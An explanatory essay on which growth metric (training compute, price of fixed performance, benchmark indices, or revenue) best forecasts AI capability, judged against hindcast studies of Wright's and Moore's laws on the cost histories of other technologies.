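# Which growth metric best forecasts AI capability: compute, price, benchmarks and economic output compared with the record of other technologies

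## What counts as a good forecast of AI capability?

A forecast of AI capability estimates what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, such as pass a certain exam or finish a week of programming without help. Forecasters usually extend the trend of a measure that has changed steadily, rather than work out the date from first principles. That measure is nearly always the computing power used to train a model, the price of a given level of performance, test scores, or the money earned and work done by AI. The choice matters because the four change at different rates and none of them is capability itself.

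People extrapolated trends in aircraft, solar panels and memory chips long before they did so for AI. Researchers have since tested which extrapolation rules worked by hiding the later data, forecasting it from the earlier data, and comparing the forecast with what happened. AI forecasts should pass the same test.

### The four kinds of metric

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their day, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training compute measures an input, so it indicates capability only to the extent that more arithmetic makes a better model. It misses gains from better training methods and from letting a finished model work longer on each answer.

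The price of a fixed performance is the least anyone has to pay to reach a given score on a given test. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked this price on five benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. One of the five is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. According to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026), a score of 75% on it cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025, with a model from OpenAI's o3 series, and $0.0004 in mid-2026, with GPT-5.6 Luna. A falling price for an existing ability does not by itself show that new abilities are coming. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that while the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, the price of running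 frontier models rose three- to eighteenfold.

Benchmark results come closest to measuring what most people mean by capability. A single test stops distinguishing between models once they score near 100%, so Epoch AI combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score. Epoch AI set the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models without that step. Another widely used measure is the time horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time.

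A benchmark directly measures only performance on its own tasks, so it is a proxy for useful work, and sometimes an imprecise one. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard that Epoch AI holds its employees to.

Economic output covers both revenue and uplift, the factor by which AI raises its users' output. The AI developer Anthropic put its run-rate revenue at about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A run rate scales recent sales up to a year, in this case 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions. Actual third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion over four quarters, so the annual figure depends on how it is calculated. Revenue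 presumably rises when models become more capable, but it also rises when a sales team does well or a rival runs short of chips.

### Two tasks that are easy to confuse

Six years of growth in training compute at a steady rate would support a forecast of training compute, but would not be enough on its own to forecast AI capability.

Most of the historical evidence is about forecasting a series from its own past, such as predicting next year's price of solar panels from the prices of earlier years. Forecasting one quantity from another, such as capability from compute, requires knowing both how much compute there will be and how capability responds to it. An error in either carries over into the forecast.

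In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested several rules on cost and production data for 62 technologies and pointed out that the rules forecast different things. Moore's law in its general form, by which unit cost falls a constant percentage each year, forecasts the cost at a given date. Under Wright's law, unit cost falls a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, so the law forecasts the cost at a given level of production. Using it to forecast the cost at a given date also requires a forecast of production.

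The link between training compute and capability is hard to estimate for AI because doing so requires systems for which both are known. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record on 62 selected AI systems and found only seven with both a training-compute estimate and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight models in the sample, whose parameters anyone can download, have compute estimates, but none has a time horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 26 have time horizons but 19 lack a compute estimate, including every closed release from 2026. Costa draws a line through the seven points but declines to treat it as a stable law.

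### Exponential growth, doubling times and logarithms

Most of these series grow exponentially: they multiply by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. The doubling time is another way to express that factor, and the conversion is

doubling time in years = log 2 ÷ log (growth factor per year).

Training compute grows fivefold a year, so its doubling time is 0.301 ÷ 0.699, or 0.43 years, which is the 5.2 months that Epoch AI quotes. AI chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year and takes 1.7 years to double. At these rates, training compute multiplies by 125 over three years and chip performance per dollar by 3.3. The same calculation gives halving times, so a price that falls thirteenfold a year halves about every three months.

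On an ordinary chart, an exponential series looks almost flat at first and then rises off the top. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000, and exponential growth appears as a straight line. Poleg plots the largest AI training runs since 2010 on an axis where each unit is a tenfold increase. On that chart, growth of fivefold a year is a rise of 0.7 units a year.

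Extrapolating a trend like this compounds small uncertainties in its growth rate. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year for growth in training compute. Over four years, the low end multiplies compute by 256 and the high end by 1,296.

The ECI is an exception. It goes up by adding points, and because capability has no natural unit, 14 points can't be converted into a percentage.

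### Hindcasting

A forecast made today takes years to check. A hindcast, or backtest, gets an answer sooner by pretending that today is some date in the past. With annual prices for 1990 to 2010, it goes like this:

1. Choose a cut-off, say 2000, and hide everything later.
2. Fit the rule to the data up to 2000 only.
3. Use the fitted rule to forecast 2001, 2002 and so on to 2010.
4. Score each forecast against the actual price.
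5. Move the cut-off to 2001 and do it all again, until the data run out.

Moving the cut-off reduces the risk that a rule looks accurate because of one lucky starting year. It also yields many errors at each distance ahead, which show how quickly a rule's accuracy declines over longer forecasts. Nagy and colleagues ran this procedure for five rules and collected 37,745 errors. These provide somewhat less evidence than their number suggests, because forecasts from 2000 and 2001, for example, share nearly all their data and tend to miss in the same direction. Nagy and colleagues accounted for this overlap in their statistical model. Hindcasts of a short AI series have the same problem, with far fewer data points.

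For quantities that change by large multiples, log error is a better score than the plain difference between forecast and actual value. Log error is the logarithm of the forecast minus the logarithm of the actual value. If the actual price is $100, forecasts of $200 and $50 are both off by a factor of two, but the first misses by $100 and the second by only $50. Their log errors in base 10 are the same size, +0.3 and −0.3. A log error of 0.5 is a miss by a factor of about three, and a log error of 1 is a miss by a factor of ten.

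Forecasters often summarize many errors with the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Suppose three forecasts have log errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The squares are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.25, their average is 0.09, and the RMSE is 0.3, a typical miss by a factor of two. A simple average of the errors would be 0.23. The RMSE is higher because squaring gives the largest error more weight.

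### Why a better fit can make a worse forecast

Goodness of fit is how closely a trend line matches the data it was fitted to. Published trend lines usually come with a figure for it, but that figure is a poor guide to how well the line will forecast.

A model that fits past prices better can forecast future prices worse. Suppose a part costs $100, $80 and $70 in three successive years. A constant fall of about 16% a year matches each price to within 3%. A quadratic curve through the logarithms of the prices has one more parameter and fits all three exactly. For four years after the last observation, the constant fall predicts a price of $34. The curve reaches its minimum after one year, then rises, and predicts $100. If the actual price is $32, the base-10 log error is 0.02 for the constant fall and 0.5 for the curve.

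This is overfitting, because the spare parameter has fitted an accident of the data. Serious proposals can overfit too. Nagy and colleagues tried a rule from the economist William Nordhaus that combines Moore's and Wright's laws, so that cost falls with both time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well, but its errors out of sample (on data not used to fit it) were so large and erratic that they dropped it from the comparison. They kept a different rule, which used both annual and cumulative production, but it did worse than most at long range, which they attributed to its extra parameter.

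A logistic curve, or S-curve, fitted to AI progress today can't predict when growth will level off. Such a curve starts out exponential and flattens towards a ceiling, which matches the common expectation that growth will slow eventually, and it may well be right about the distant future. METR argues against fitting one to its time horizons because their growth has shown no sign of slowing and the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential. With only that part to fit, tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings.

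### Four requirements for a metric

A metric must meet four requirements to forecast AI capability. First, it must mean the same thing from year to year. METR replaced its original set of tasks with a larger one, and Costa compared the seven systems with results on both. A doubling of the time horizon on the old set corresponded to a rise of about 2.3 times on the new one, so joining the two records would change the trend even if the models stayed the same. Corrections can also change the trend. When METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. METR also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Epoch AI fits the ECI to all its data at once, so new results can change an old model's score. A hindcast from 2024 that relies on today's scores therefore uses some information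 that was not available in 2024.

The metric must also be available before the capability it forecasts. Compute has an advantage in principle, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build and outsiders can watch the construction. In practice, closed developers now disclose little about what they spend on each model. Benchmark scores exist only once there is a model to test, and METR needs at least one to two weeks for a measurement and skips some releases. Revenue comes later still. Anthropic gave investors its third-quarter figure on 14 October (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*), only two weeks after the quarter ended, but that revenue came from models already on sale.

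A metric should also beat a simple trend in calendar time, out of sample, which is the comparison forecasters most often skip. Nearly everything about AI has gone up since 2020, so nearly any two AI series correlate, and a forecaster can extend the trend in past ECI scores using only the date. Compute is useful only if it forecasts better than that trend. While compute grows at a constant rate, the two methods give almost the same forecast, so data from those periods can't show which is better. The informative periods are the ones in which something speeds up or slows down. For example, the ECI began rising faster in late 2024. Extending the earlier trend would have given forecasts that were well short of the actual scores, so a metric that gave warning of the change would have been useful.

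Finally, the metric needs to relate to something people care about, such as jobs, scientific results or danger. METR explains that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, because the test tasks come mostly from software and related fields, have clear success criteria, and suit a newcomer with no background knowledge of the project. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls the use of complex benchmarks to anticipate automation "fundamentally flawed". Its chief example is GDPval, for which OpenAI had hundreds of experts write realistic tasks from a wide range of occupations. GDPval is about as close to real work as an exam has come, but a high score on it does not show when anyone's job will change.

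## Which rules best predicted the cost of other technologies?

Wright's law was the most accurate rule, by a small margin, in the hindcasts that Nagy and colleagues ran on 62 technologies. Moore's law was nearly as accurate, and the other rules in the final comparison were not much worse. The choice of technology affected the size of the errors about ten times as much as the choice of rule.

### Six rules for falling costs

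The 62 technologies include transistors, beer and many industrial chemicals. Nagy and colleagues used every technology for which they could find at least ten consecutive years of data on both production and unit cost. The longest series covered 39 years. They adjusted costs for inflation.

In the formulas below, y is unit cost, t is the year, q is production in that year and x is cumulative production, the total made so far. The forecaster fits the constants a, b and c to each technology's past data.

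| Rule | Formula | What lowers cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | log y = a·t + b | Time |
| Wright | log y = a·log x + b | Experience |
| Lagged Wright | log y = a·log(x − q) + b | Experience up to last year |
| Goddard | log y = a·log q + b | Scale |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | log y = a·log q + c·log(x − q) + b | Scale and experience |
| Nordhaus | log y = a·t + c·log x + b | Time and experience |

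Theodore Wright proposed his law for aircraft in 1936. People usually explain it as learning by doing: the more planes a factory has built, the more its workers and managers know about building them. Under Goddard's rule, the savings come from economies of scale instead, so costs depend only on the current rate of production and go back up if it falls.

Wright's law is often written as y = B·x^(−w), where y is unit cost, B is a constant, x is cumulative production and w is the experience exponent. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by 2^(−w), so cost falls by about 20% when w is 0.33.

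### How the rules compared

In their hindcasts, Nagy and colleagues did not force the fitted line to pass through the latest observation. If a product's latest cost was above its trend, the forecast for the following year dropped suddenly. This method adds to the error at short range, but they found that it made the errors more stable.

The comparison gave an advantage to rules that use production, such as Wright's law, over Moore's law, which needs only the date. A Wright's law forecast for 2005 made with data up to 2000 also used the actual production figures for 2001 to 2005, which nobody had in 2000.

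A plain average of the errors would have been misleading, because long-range errors are larger. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the absolute log error grew roughly in a straight line:

√|log error| = α + β × years ahead

Each rule has its own α (the error at the start) and β (how fast the error grows), and each technology shifts both up or down. Nagy and colleagues treated these shifts as random draws from one distribution, which let them describe all the errors with 16 parameters instead of the 620 needed to fit every technology and rule separately.

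With Nordhaus's rule excluded, α ranged from 0.16 to 0.19 and β from 0.024 to 0.028 across the other five rules. Goddard's rule had a significantly higher α than any other, so it was worse at short range. The Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen rule had a significantly higher β than Goddard's and both versions of Wright's, so it was worse at long range. Errors from Moore's law also grew faster than those from Wright's, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

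Over ten years, the lowest α and β among the five rules together give a typical miss by a factor of about 1.4, and the highest give 1.7. Technologies varied much more, with α ranging from 0.10 below the average to 0.17 above it, and β from 0.018 below to 0.015 above. The ten-year miss ranges from about 6% at the easy end of both ranges to a factor of 3.7 at the hard end. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast, so the worst of the five rules would probably give a more accurate forecast for beer than the best would for a volatile technology.

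Computer hardware improved much faster than beer, but the costs of both followed the same kinds of curve, so predicting costs in information technology did not require a separate rule.

Goddard's weak start suggests that experience helps predict costs in a way that current production doesn't. Still, the rule was not much worse than the others, which suggests that economies of scale explain a good deal of the change in costs. The hindcasts hardly tested Goddard's prediction that costs rise when annual production falls, because production seldom fell much in these data.

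Nordhaus's rule failed for a different reason. Time and cumulative production usually rise together, so past data can't establish how much of the fall in cost is due to each. A small change in the data can greatly change the estimated split, and therefore the forecast. The same correlation explains why Moore's and Wright's laws were almost equally accurate.

### Sahal's identity

In 1979 Sahal pointed out that Wright's law follows automatically if cost falls exponentially and cumulative production grows exponentially. With natural logarithms, the derivation takes three lines:

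1. Cost falls with time as y = B·exp(−mt), and cumulative production grows as x = A·exp(gt).
2. Solving the second equation for time gives t = log(x/A) ÷ g.
3. Putting that into the first gives y = B·(x/A)^(−m/g).

The last line is Wright's law with an exponent of m/g. Nothing in the derivation requires experience to have any effect on cost.

Suppose cost falls 10% a year and cumulative production grows 20% a year. Then m is −log 0.9, or 0.105, and g is log 1.2, or 0.182. The exponent is 0.105 ÷ 0.182, or about 0.58, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 33%. The annual rates give the same result, since cumulative production doubles in 3.8 years and a 10% annual decline cuts cost by 33% over that time.

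Real technologies come close to this. Nagy and colleagues measured m, g and w separately for each technology and found that w was nearly always about m/g. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues repeated the exercise using a different method to fit the rules. For solar panels, m/g and w were both 0.38. For transistors, m/g was 0.86 and w was 0.85. The match was looser for laser diodes, whose production grew very erratically, with m/g at 0.36 and w at 0.27.

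While production grows at a constant rate, the two rules give the same forecast, so no amount of data can show which is better. Their forecasts differ when the growth rate changes. The table continues the example above from a current cost of $100 and shows the forecast for ten years later.

| Production over the ten years | Moore | Wright |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative total keeps growing 20% a year | $35 | $35 |
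| Cumulative total grows 50% a year | $35 | $10 |
| Annual production stays at today's level | $35 | $57 |
| Production stops | $35 | $100 |

Nagy and colleagues had too few technologies with this kind of break to say which column is right. They suspected that Moore's law would do worse over long periods, partly because their earlier paper, *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011), had found that progress in computing sped up over the decades, which a constant yearly rate can't capture. However, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues cite work by Magee and others on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents per year, did not grow exponentially.

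### A second test of experience curves

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues designed their hindcasts to show how large an error a forecaster should expect, as well as which rule does better. They used 51 technologies, mostly from the database that Nagy and colleagues had used, so their study checks the method more than it adds new cases.

They fitted the rules to yearly changes instead of levels:

- Wright: change in log cost = −w × change in log cumulative production + random shock
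- Moore: change in log cost = −m + random shock

Forecasts therefore start from the latest cost, and a shock this year shifts the cost in every later year. The Moore version is a random walk with drift. Farmer and Lafond (2015) had already used it in *How predictable is technological progress?* to work out how forecast errors grow with time.

Each fit used only five yearly changes (six years of data), and forecasts ran up to 20 years ahead. As before, the Wright forecasts used actual future production. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues scaled each error by how much that technology's cost normally fluctuated, because otherwise a few volatile products such as memory chips would have dominated the pooled results.

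They also had to guess how much of each product people had made before the records began, so they assumed that production had always grown at its average recorded rate. A product with 100 units in its first recorded year and growth of 10% a year would start with 1,000 units of cumulative production. The correction matters most for products whose production grows slowly. Milk had an exponent of 2.6, which means its cost falls 83% each time cumulative production doubles, but at its growth rate a doubling takes about a century.

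Wright's law again did slightly better than Moore's. The gap was widest at the longest range, where there were few forecasts to judge by. The two rules usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so averaging their forecasts would not have helped much.

Part of the reason is that adding up production smooths it. A bad year can halve annual production but barely dents the growth of a total that has built up over decades. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues derived an approximate formula for this:

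variance of growth in cumulative production ≈ variance of growth in annual production × tanh(g/2)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which for small numbers is close to the number itself. With production growing about 10% a year, the typical fluctuation in cumulative growth is about 22% of that in annual growth. For primary aluminium, the actual fluctuations were 0.256 in annual production and 0.040 in the cumulative total, both in log units, so the log of cumulative production rose almost linearly with time.

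Smooth growth also makes the exponent hard to estimate. A forecaster can see how cost responds to production if production grows 5% one year and 60% the next, but growth of 20% every year only repeats the same comparison. Wright's law is most likely to beat Moore's when production grows unevenly, and production of most of these products grew smoothly.

The choice between the two rules can make little difference, as it did for solar panels. Based on 41 years of data and an assumption of steady growth in production, both rules forecast that prices would fall about 11.4% a year. Wright's law gave a slightly narrower range of likely outcomes.

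Unlike the comparisons that ended in a near-tie, Alberth's 2008 study found that experience curves predicted costs far better than a time trend. Its test measured how far ahead the forecasts were in doublings of production instead of years. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues give more weight to systematic hindcasts that use as many cut-offs as possible, and their results agree with those of Nagy and colleagues.

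*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) also suggests caution about fitting a rule too closely to each case. It backtests three versions of Wright's law and one version of Moore's law on solar costs in different countries. It rejects the version that estimates a separate exponent for each country, on both empirical and theoretical grounds.

Wright's law has an advantage in tests where future production is known, but a real forecast must predict production too. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, note that past forecasts of how technologies spread have been unreliable. Their own method, built on 120 mature technologies, gives a 90% range of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year for solar power in 2050, a factor of 16. If cumulative production were equally uncertain, a Wright's law exponent of 0.38 would give a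 nearly threefold range in cost, before counting any error in the law itself.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues consider Moore's law simpler than Wright's law and almost as accurate for forecasting costs at a given date if growth continues as usual. Wright's law is more useful for estimating what would happen if someone built twice as much, provided that production itself lowers costs.

### Does more production cause lower costs?

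Governments often subsidise new technologies, arguing that extra production will push costs down the experience curve. William Nordhaus objects that the curve doesn't measure the effect of production on cost, because lower prices also raise production by making people buy more, and some improvements come from outside the industry regardless of how much it makes.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out a simple model of the problem that Nordhaus published in 2014. Cost falls at a rate a for outside reasons, and experience lowers it further with a true exponent b. Sales grow at a rate d for reasons unrelated to price, and also rise by ε% for each 1% fall in price. With everything growing exponentially, a forecaster who fits an ordinary experience curve will measure

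w = (a + b·d) ÷ (d + a·ε).

Suppose there is no learning, so b is zero. Outside progress lowers cost by 5% a year, sales would grow 5% a year even at constant prices, and each 1% price cut adds 1% to sales. Sales then grow about 10% a year, and the measured exponent is 0.05 ÷ 0.10, or 0.5. Costs appear to fall 29% with every doubling of production, even though production has no effect on them.

Even if buyers ignore the price, the formula gives b + a/d, which is too high whenever there is outside progress. Adding a time trend should fix this in principle, but in practice experience and time are too closely correlated to separate, which is also the problem with Nordhaus's forecasting rule.

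Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied American military production in the Second World War because orders depended mainly on what the armed forces needed rather than on price, and production surged and then fell back. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut production sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car fell more or less throughout, as Wright's law would predict from the growing total number of cars built.

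They assembled three datasets: monthly labour hours for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles; early and late unit costs for 523 products; and ten indices of contract prices. For each dataset, they estimated the effects of experience and time together.

| Data | Cost reduction per doubling of experience | Reduction per month from time alone | Share of total decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
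| Labour hours | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

In the labour data, cumulative production grew about 20% a month. Multiplied by an exponent of 0.217, this growth accounts for 4.4 percentage points of the monthly decline, and time accounts for the other 2.2. Overall, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer attribute roughly half the fall in costs to cumulative production and half to time. The version published two years later, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion.

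The split between experience and time is approximate. The contract data are the weakest, because the effect of experience was not statistically significant once the model included time, and it disappeared when each category could have its own time trend. The unit-cost data have only two dates for each product. The labour data are richer, but labour is only part of cost, and a factory can reduce labour hours by buying machines. Different assumptions about production before the war also changed the result, although only implausible ones raised the share due to time above about 70%.

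A plain experience curve can still overstate the effect of experience on cost. In the unit-cost data, adding a time trend lowered the exponent from 0.098 to 0.055. If experience accounts for half of a technology's cost decline, doubling the growth rate of cumulative production would make costs fall 50% faster. Wright's law would predict that they fall twice as fast, and Moore's law would predict no change in the rate.

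Researchers also disagree about what "experience" consists of. Leonard Rapping argued in 1965 that wartime builders of Liberty cargo ships needed fewer hours per ship because workers and organisations had learned. Peter Thompson later collected better data on the shipyards' equipment and found that most of the gain came from added capital. Kazuhiro Mishina studied the Boeing plant that made the B-17 bomber and found that productivity stopped improving when production slowed, which is hard to explain if learning depends on cumulative output. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer did not find that pattern across their wider data.

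Research spending may also explain why costs fall as production grows. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, whose forecasting rule appears above, studied a chemical company and found the tightest link between production and cost in products that had their own research projects. They attributed this to past sales raising expected future sales, which makes cost-cutting research more worthwhile. Cumulative production would then predict costs well even if workers learned nothing from making the product.

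### Limits of the historical record

These tests cover technologies whose units stayed recognisable for at least a decade. A tonne of aluminium was much the same in 1990 as in 1970, but a transistor in a modern chip differs greatly from an early one sold separately. Nagy and colleagues acknowledged this problem but still counted transistors. When a product changes a lot, cost per unit can leave out much of the progress, or show progress that buyers would not recognise.

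Failures are also largely missing from the data, because people compile long records of cost and production for products that succeed. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias because their series come from published experience curves. They also started from a list of technologies that had improved significantly, and removed one whose production had not grown. A National Academies workshop summary gives the Lockheed Tristar airliner and nuclear reactors in the United States and France as examples of costs rising with experience. The hindcasts show how well the rules work for technologies that kept getting cheaper, but a forecaster of a young technology doesn't yet know whether it will be one of them.

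Nearly all of the tests forecast cost, often using market price as a proxy. None of the rules predicts what new things a technology will be able to do. The closest AI metric is the price of a fixed level of performance, so the record of solar panels and chemicals supports extrapolating that price more directly than extrapolating benchmark scores or time horizons.

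## How far ahead could those rules see?

A typical ten-year cost forecast misses by about 12% for a steady product such as milk, and by a factor of eight for memory chips. Both figures come from a formula that Farmer and Lafond derived for the expected error of a forecast. The error depends on how much a technology's cost fluctuates, how many years of data there are, and how far ahead the forecast goes.

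### Why errors grow

Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift, so the logarithm of cost moves each year by an average step, the drift, plus a lasting random shock. Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks in natural logs, m the number of yearly changes in the data, and t the number of years ahead. The expected error follows in five steps:

1. The actual log cost after t years is today's value, plus t times the true drift, plus t new shocks.
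2. The forecast is today's value plus t times the estimated drift.
3. The error is therefore t times the mistake in the drift, less the sum of the new shocks.
4. Variances of independent shocks add up, so t new shocks have a variance of K²t.
5. The estimated drift is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. Multiplying the mistake by t multiplies its variance by t², which gives K²t²/m.

Past shocks caused the mistake in the drift, and they are independent of future ones, so the two variances also add:

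forecast variance = K² × (t + t²/m)

The first term of the error is the accumulated effect of future shocks. More past data cannot reduce it, but it grows only with the square root of time because some shocks cancel others.

The second term comes from misjudging the trend. A drift estimate that is too steep adds the same error every year, so the errors don't cancel and the total grows in proportion to time. The two terms are equal when t equals m. For a forecaster who has five yearly changes and looks more than five years ahead, the trend estimate is therefore a larger source of expected error than future shocks.

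As an illustration, suppose K is 0.4, so that a typical shock multiplies or divides the cost by about 1.5.

| Yearly changes in the data (m) | Years ahead (t) | t | t²/m | Standard deviation of the log error | One-standard-deviation range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 1.5 times either way |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.88 | 2.4 times either way |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.26 | 3.5 times either way |
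| 3 | 5 | 5 | 8.3 | 1.46 | 4.3 times either way |

If a five-year forecast is $100 and the drift (the underlying average yearly change) is estimated from five yearly changes, the range is $28 to $354, and about a third of outcomes should fall outside it. Knowing the drift perfectly would narrow the range to about $42 to $240.

These figures assume that K is known, but a forecaster has to estimate it from the same few changes. With five changes, this roughly doubles the expected squared error relative to the estimated K. In the example, a 95% range five years ahead would extend by a factor of about 12 in either direction if K were known to be 0.4, and by a factor of more than 30 if 0.4 were only an estimate. With three changes, the expected squared error is infinite by the same measure, because the changes can be nearly equal by chance and make a volatile series look smooth.

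Lafond and colleagues extended the formula to Wright's law. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate, the expected error is the same as for Moore's law with shocks of the same size. If the growth rate had been steady and then doubled, the trend term would quadruple, because the forecast would extend the estimated exponent over twice as much new experience.

### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

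Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The other 13 included crude oil and nuclear power. Like the other hindcasts, this test is therefore biased towards successful technologies.

The 53 differ greatly in volatility. This table applies the simple formula to five of them, assuming a forecaster with five yearly changes.

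| Technology | Typical yearly fall in cost | K | Range five years ahead | Range ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 2% | 0.02 | 1.07 times | 1.12 times |
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |
| DRAM memory chips | 36% | 0.38 | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 14 times | 94 times |

Technologies that improved faster were generally more volatile. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in log cost. Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect this. They suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

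A forecast with a wide range can still be useful. For DRAM, the central forecast is that cost will fall 90% in five years, with a one-standard-deviation range of 65% to 97%. The forecaster can be fairly sure that memory will get much cheaper but can't say whether it will cost a third as much or a thirtieth.

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts, each based on five yearly changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's estimated K and by the square root of t + t²/m. If the model is right, the scaled errors should all follow the same distribution, whatever the technology or forecast length. A one-year error for beer and a fifteen-year error for DRAM, for example, should both follow Student's t, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails.

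The errors grew with time much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. Shocks seemed to persist, with a bad year for costs tending to follow another bad year. So Farmer and Lafond added a correction:

change in log cost = drift + this year's shock + θ × last year's shock

They found that θ = 0.63 matched the errors at nearly every distance ahead, and the scaled errors then fell close to the single predicted curve. At this value, a shock that adds 10% to the cost this year adds about another 6% next year. In the illustration above, with K still at 0.4 and m at 5, the correction leaves the one-year range at about 1.5 times but widens the five-year range from 3.5 times to 5 times.

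The value of θ is the least secure part of the result, because Farmer and Lafond chose it to fit the errors they were explaining. Estimating θ separately for each technology and averaging gave only about 0.25, which their test of the error distribution rejected. They say their series are too short to show whether the model is correctly specified, so the errors it attributes to correlated shocks may have some other source. Even so, a single value of θ fitted the errors at 20 forecast lengths, and the errors grew in the same pattern when the test was repeated on random halves of the data.

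### Short AI series

Most AI data series cover only a few years. Roodman's prices for fixed benchmark scores, for example, start in 2023, which gives about three yearly changes. If those prices follow a random walk, error in the estimated trend adds more uncertainty than future shocks to any forecast more than three years ahead.

Testing more models in the same period doesn't solve this. The average yearly change, or drift, is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, so the values in between don't affect it. Monthly data from 2023 to 2026 give the same drift as annual data with the same endpoints. The extra data do help to estimate K, and they would also help to estimate the drift if most of the scatter were measurement error around a steady trend instead of lasting shocks.

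Published intervals for AI growth rates can also make forecasts look more certain than they are. Epoch AI's range of fourfold to sixfold a year for training compute describes uncertainty about the trend, so extending both ends forward leaves out future shocks.

An AI forecast could still be useful if K were low. If K were 0.1, even three yearly changes would give a five-year range of only 1.4 times either way. But three changes are too few to establish that K is 0.1, so a forecaster would have to borrow a value from longer series, much as Farmer and Lafond used one θ for all their technologies. Technologies that improve faster also tend to be more volatile, which is a reason not to borrow a low value. The price of DNA sequencing, the fastest improver in their data, fell by a little over a factor of two each year, while Roodman's AI prices fell by a factor of thirteen. AI is too far outside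 their data to calculate its K, but nothing in the record suggests that very fast progress is unusually smooth.

### Solar forecasts that have come due

Hindcasts depend on choices researchers make after the outcomes are known, so forecasts published in advance are a useful check. In 2013 Nagy and colleagues fitted Moore's law to the cost of electricity from home solar systems between 1977 and 2009, and forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. The range shows the expected size of the error, not confidence limits, so a substantial share of outcomes should fall outside it even if the method works.

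*Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2020*, a report from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), gives an average worldwide cost of 5.7 cents for electricity from new utility-scale solar plants that year. This is very close to the forecast, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The forecast was for rooftop solar, which costs more. It also seems to rest on the American series in Our World in Data's *Cost of generating electricity (new capacity) using photovoltaic cells in the US* (2019), which uses 2005 dollars, while IRENA uses 2020 dollars. US prices rose about 30% between those years, so the forecast is roughly 8 cents in 2020 dollars, with a range of 4 to 16.

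The comparable actual cost is 5.5 to 23.6 cents, IRENA's range for home solar systems in Australia, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States. The lowest cost was about 30% below the central forecast, and the highest was three times the forecast, well outside the expected range. The American figure lies somewhere between these, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the forecast was right for the United States. But home solar in the same five countries cost 30 to 46 cents in 2010, so the forecast was right to predict a very large fall.

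Nagy and colleagues also noted that large plants typically cost about two-thirds as much as home systems. Two-thirds of 8 cents is a little over 5 cents, close to the actual 5.7. This is encouraging, though it relies on a rule of thumb and compares an American series with a global average.

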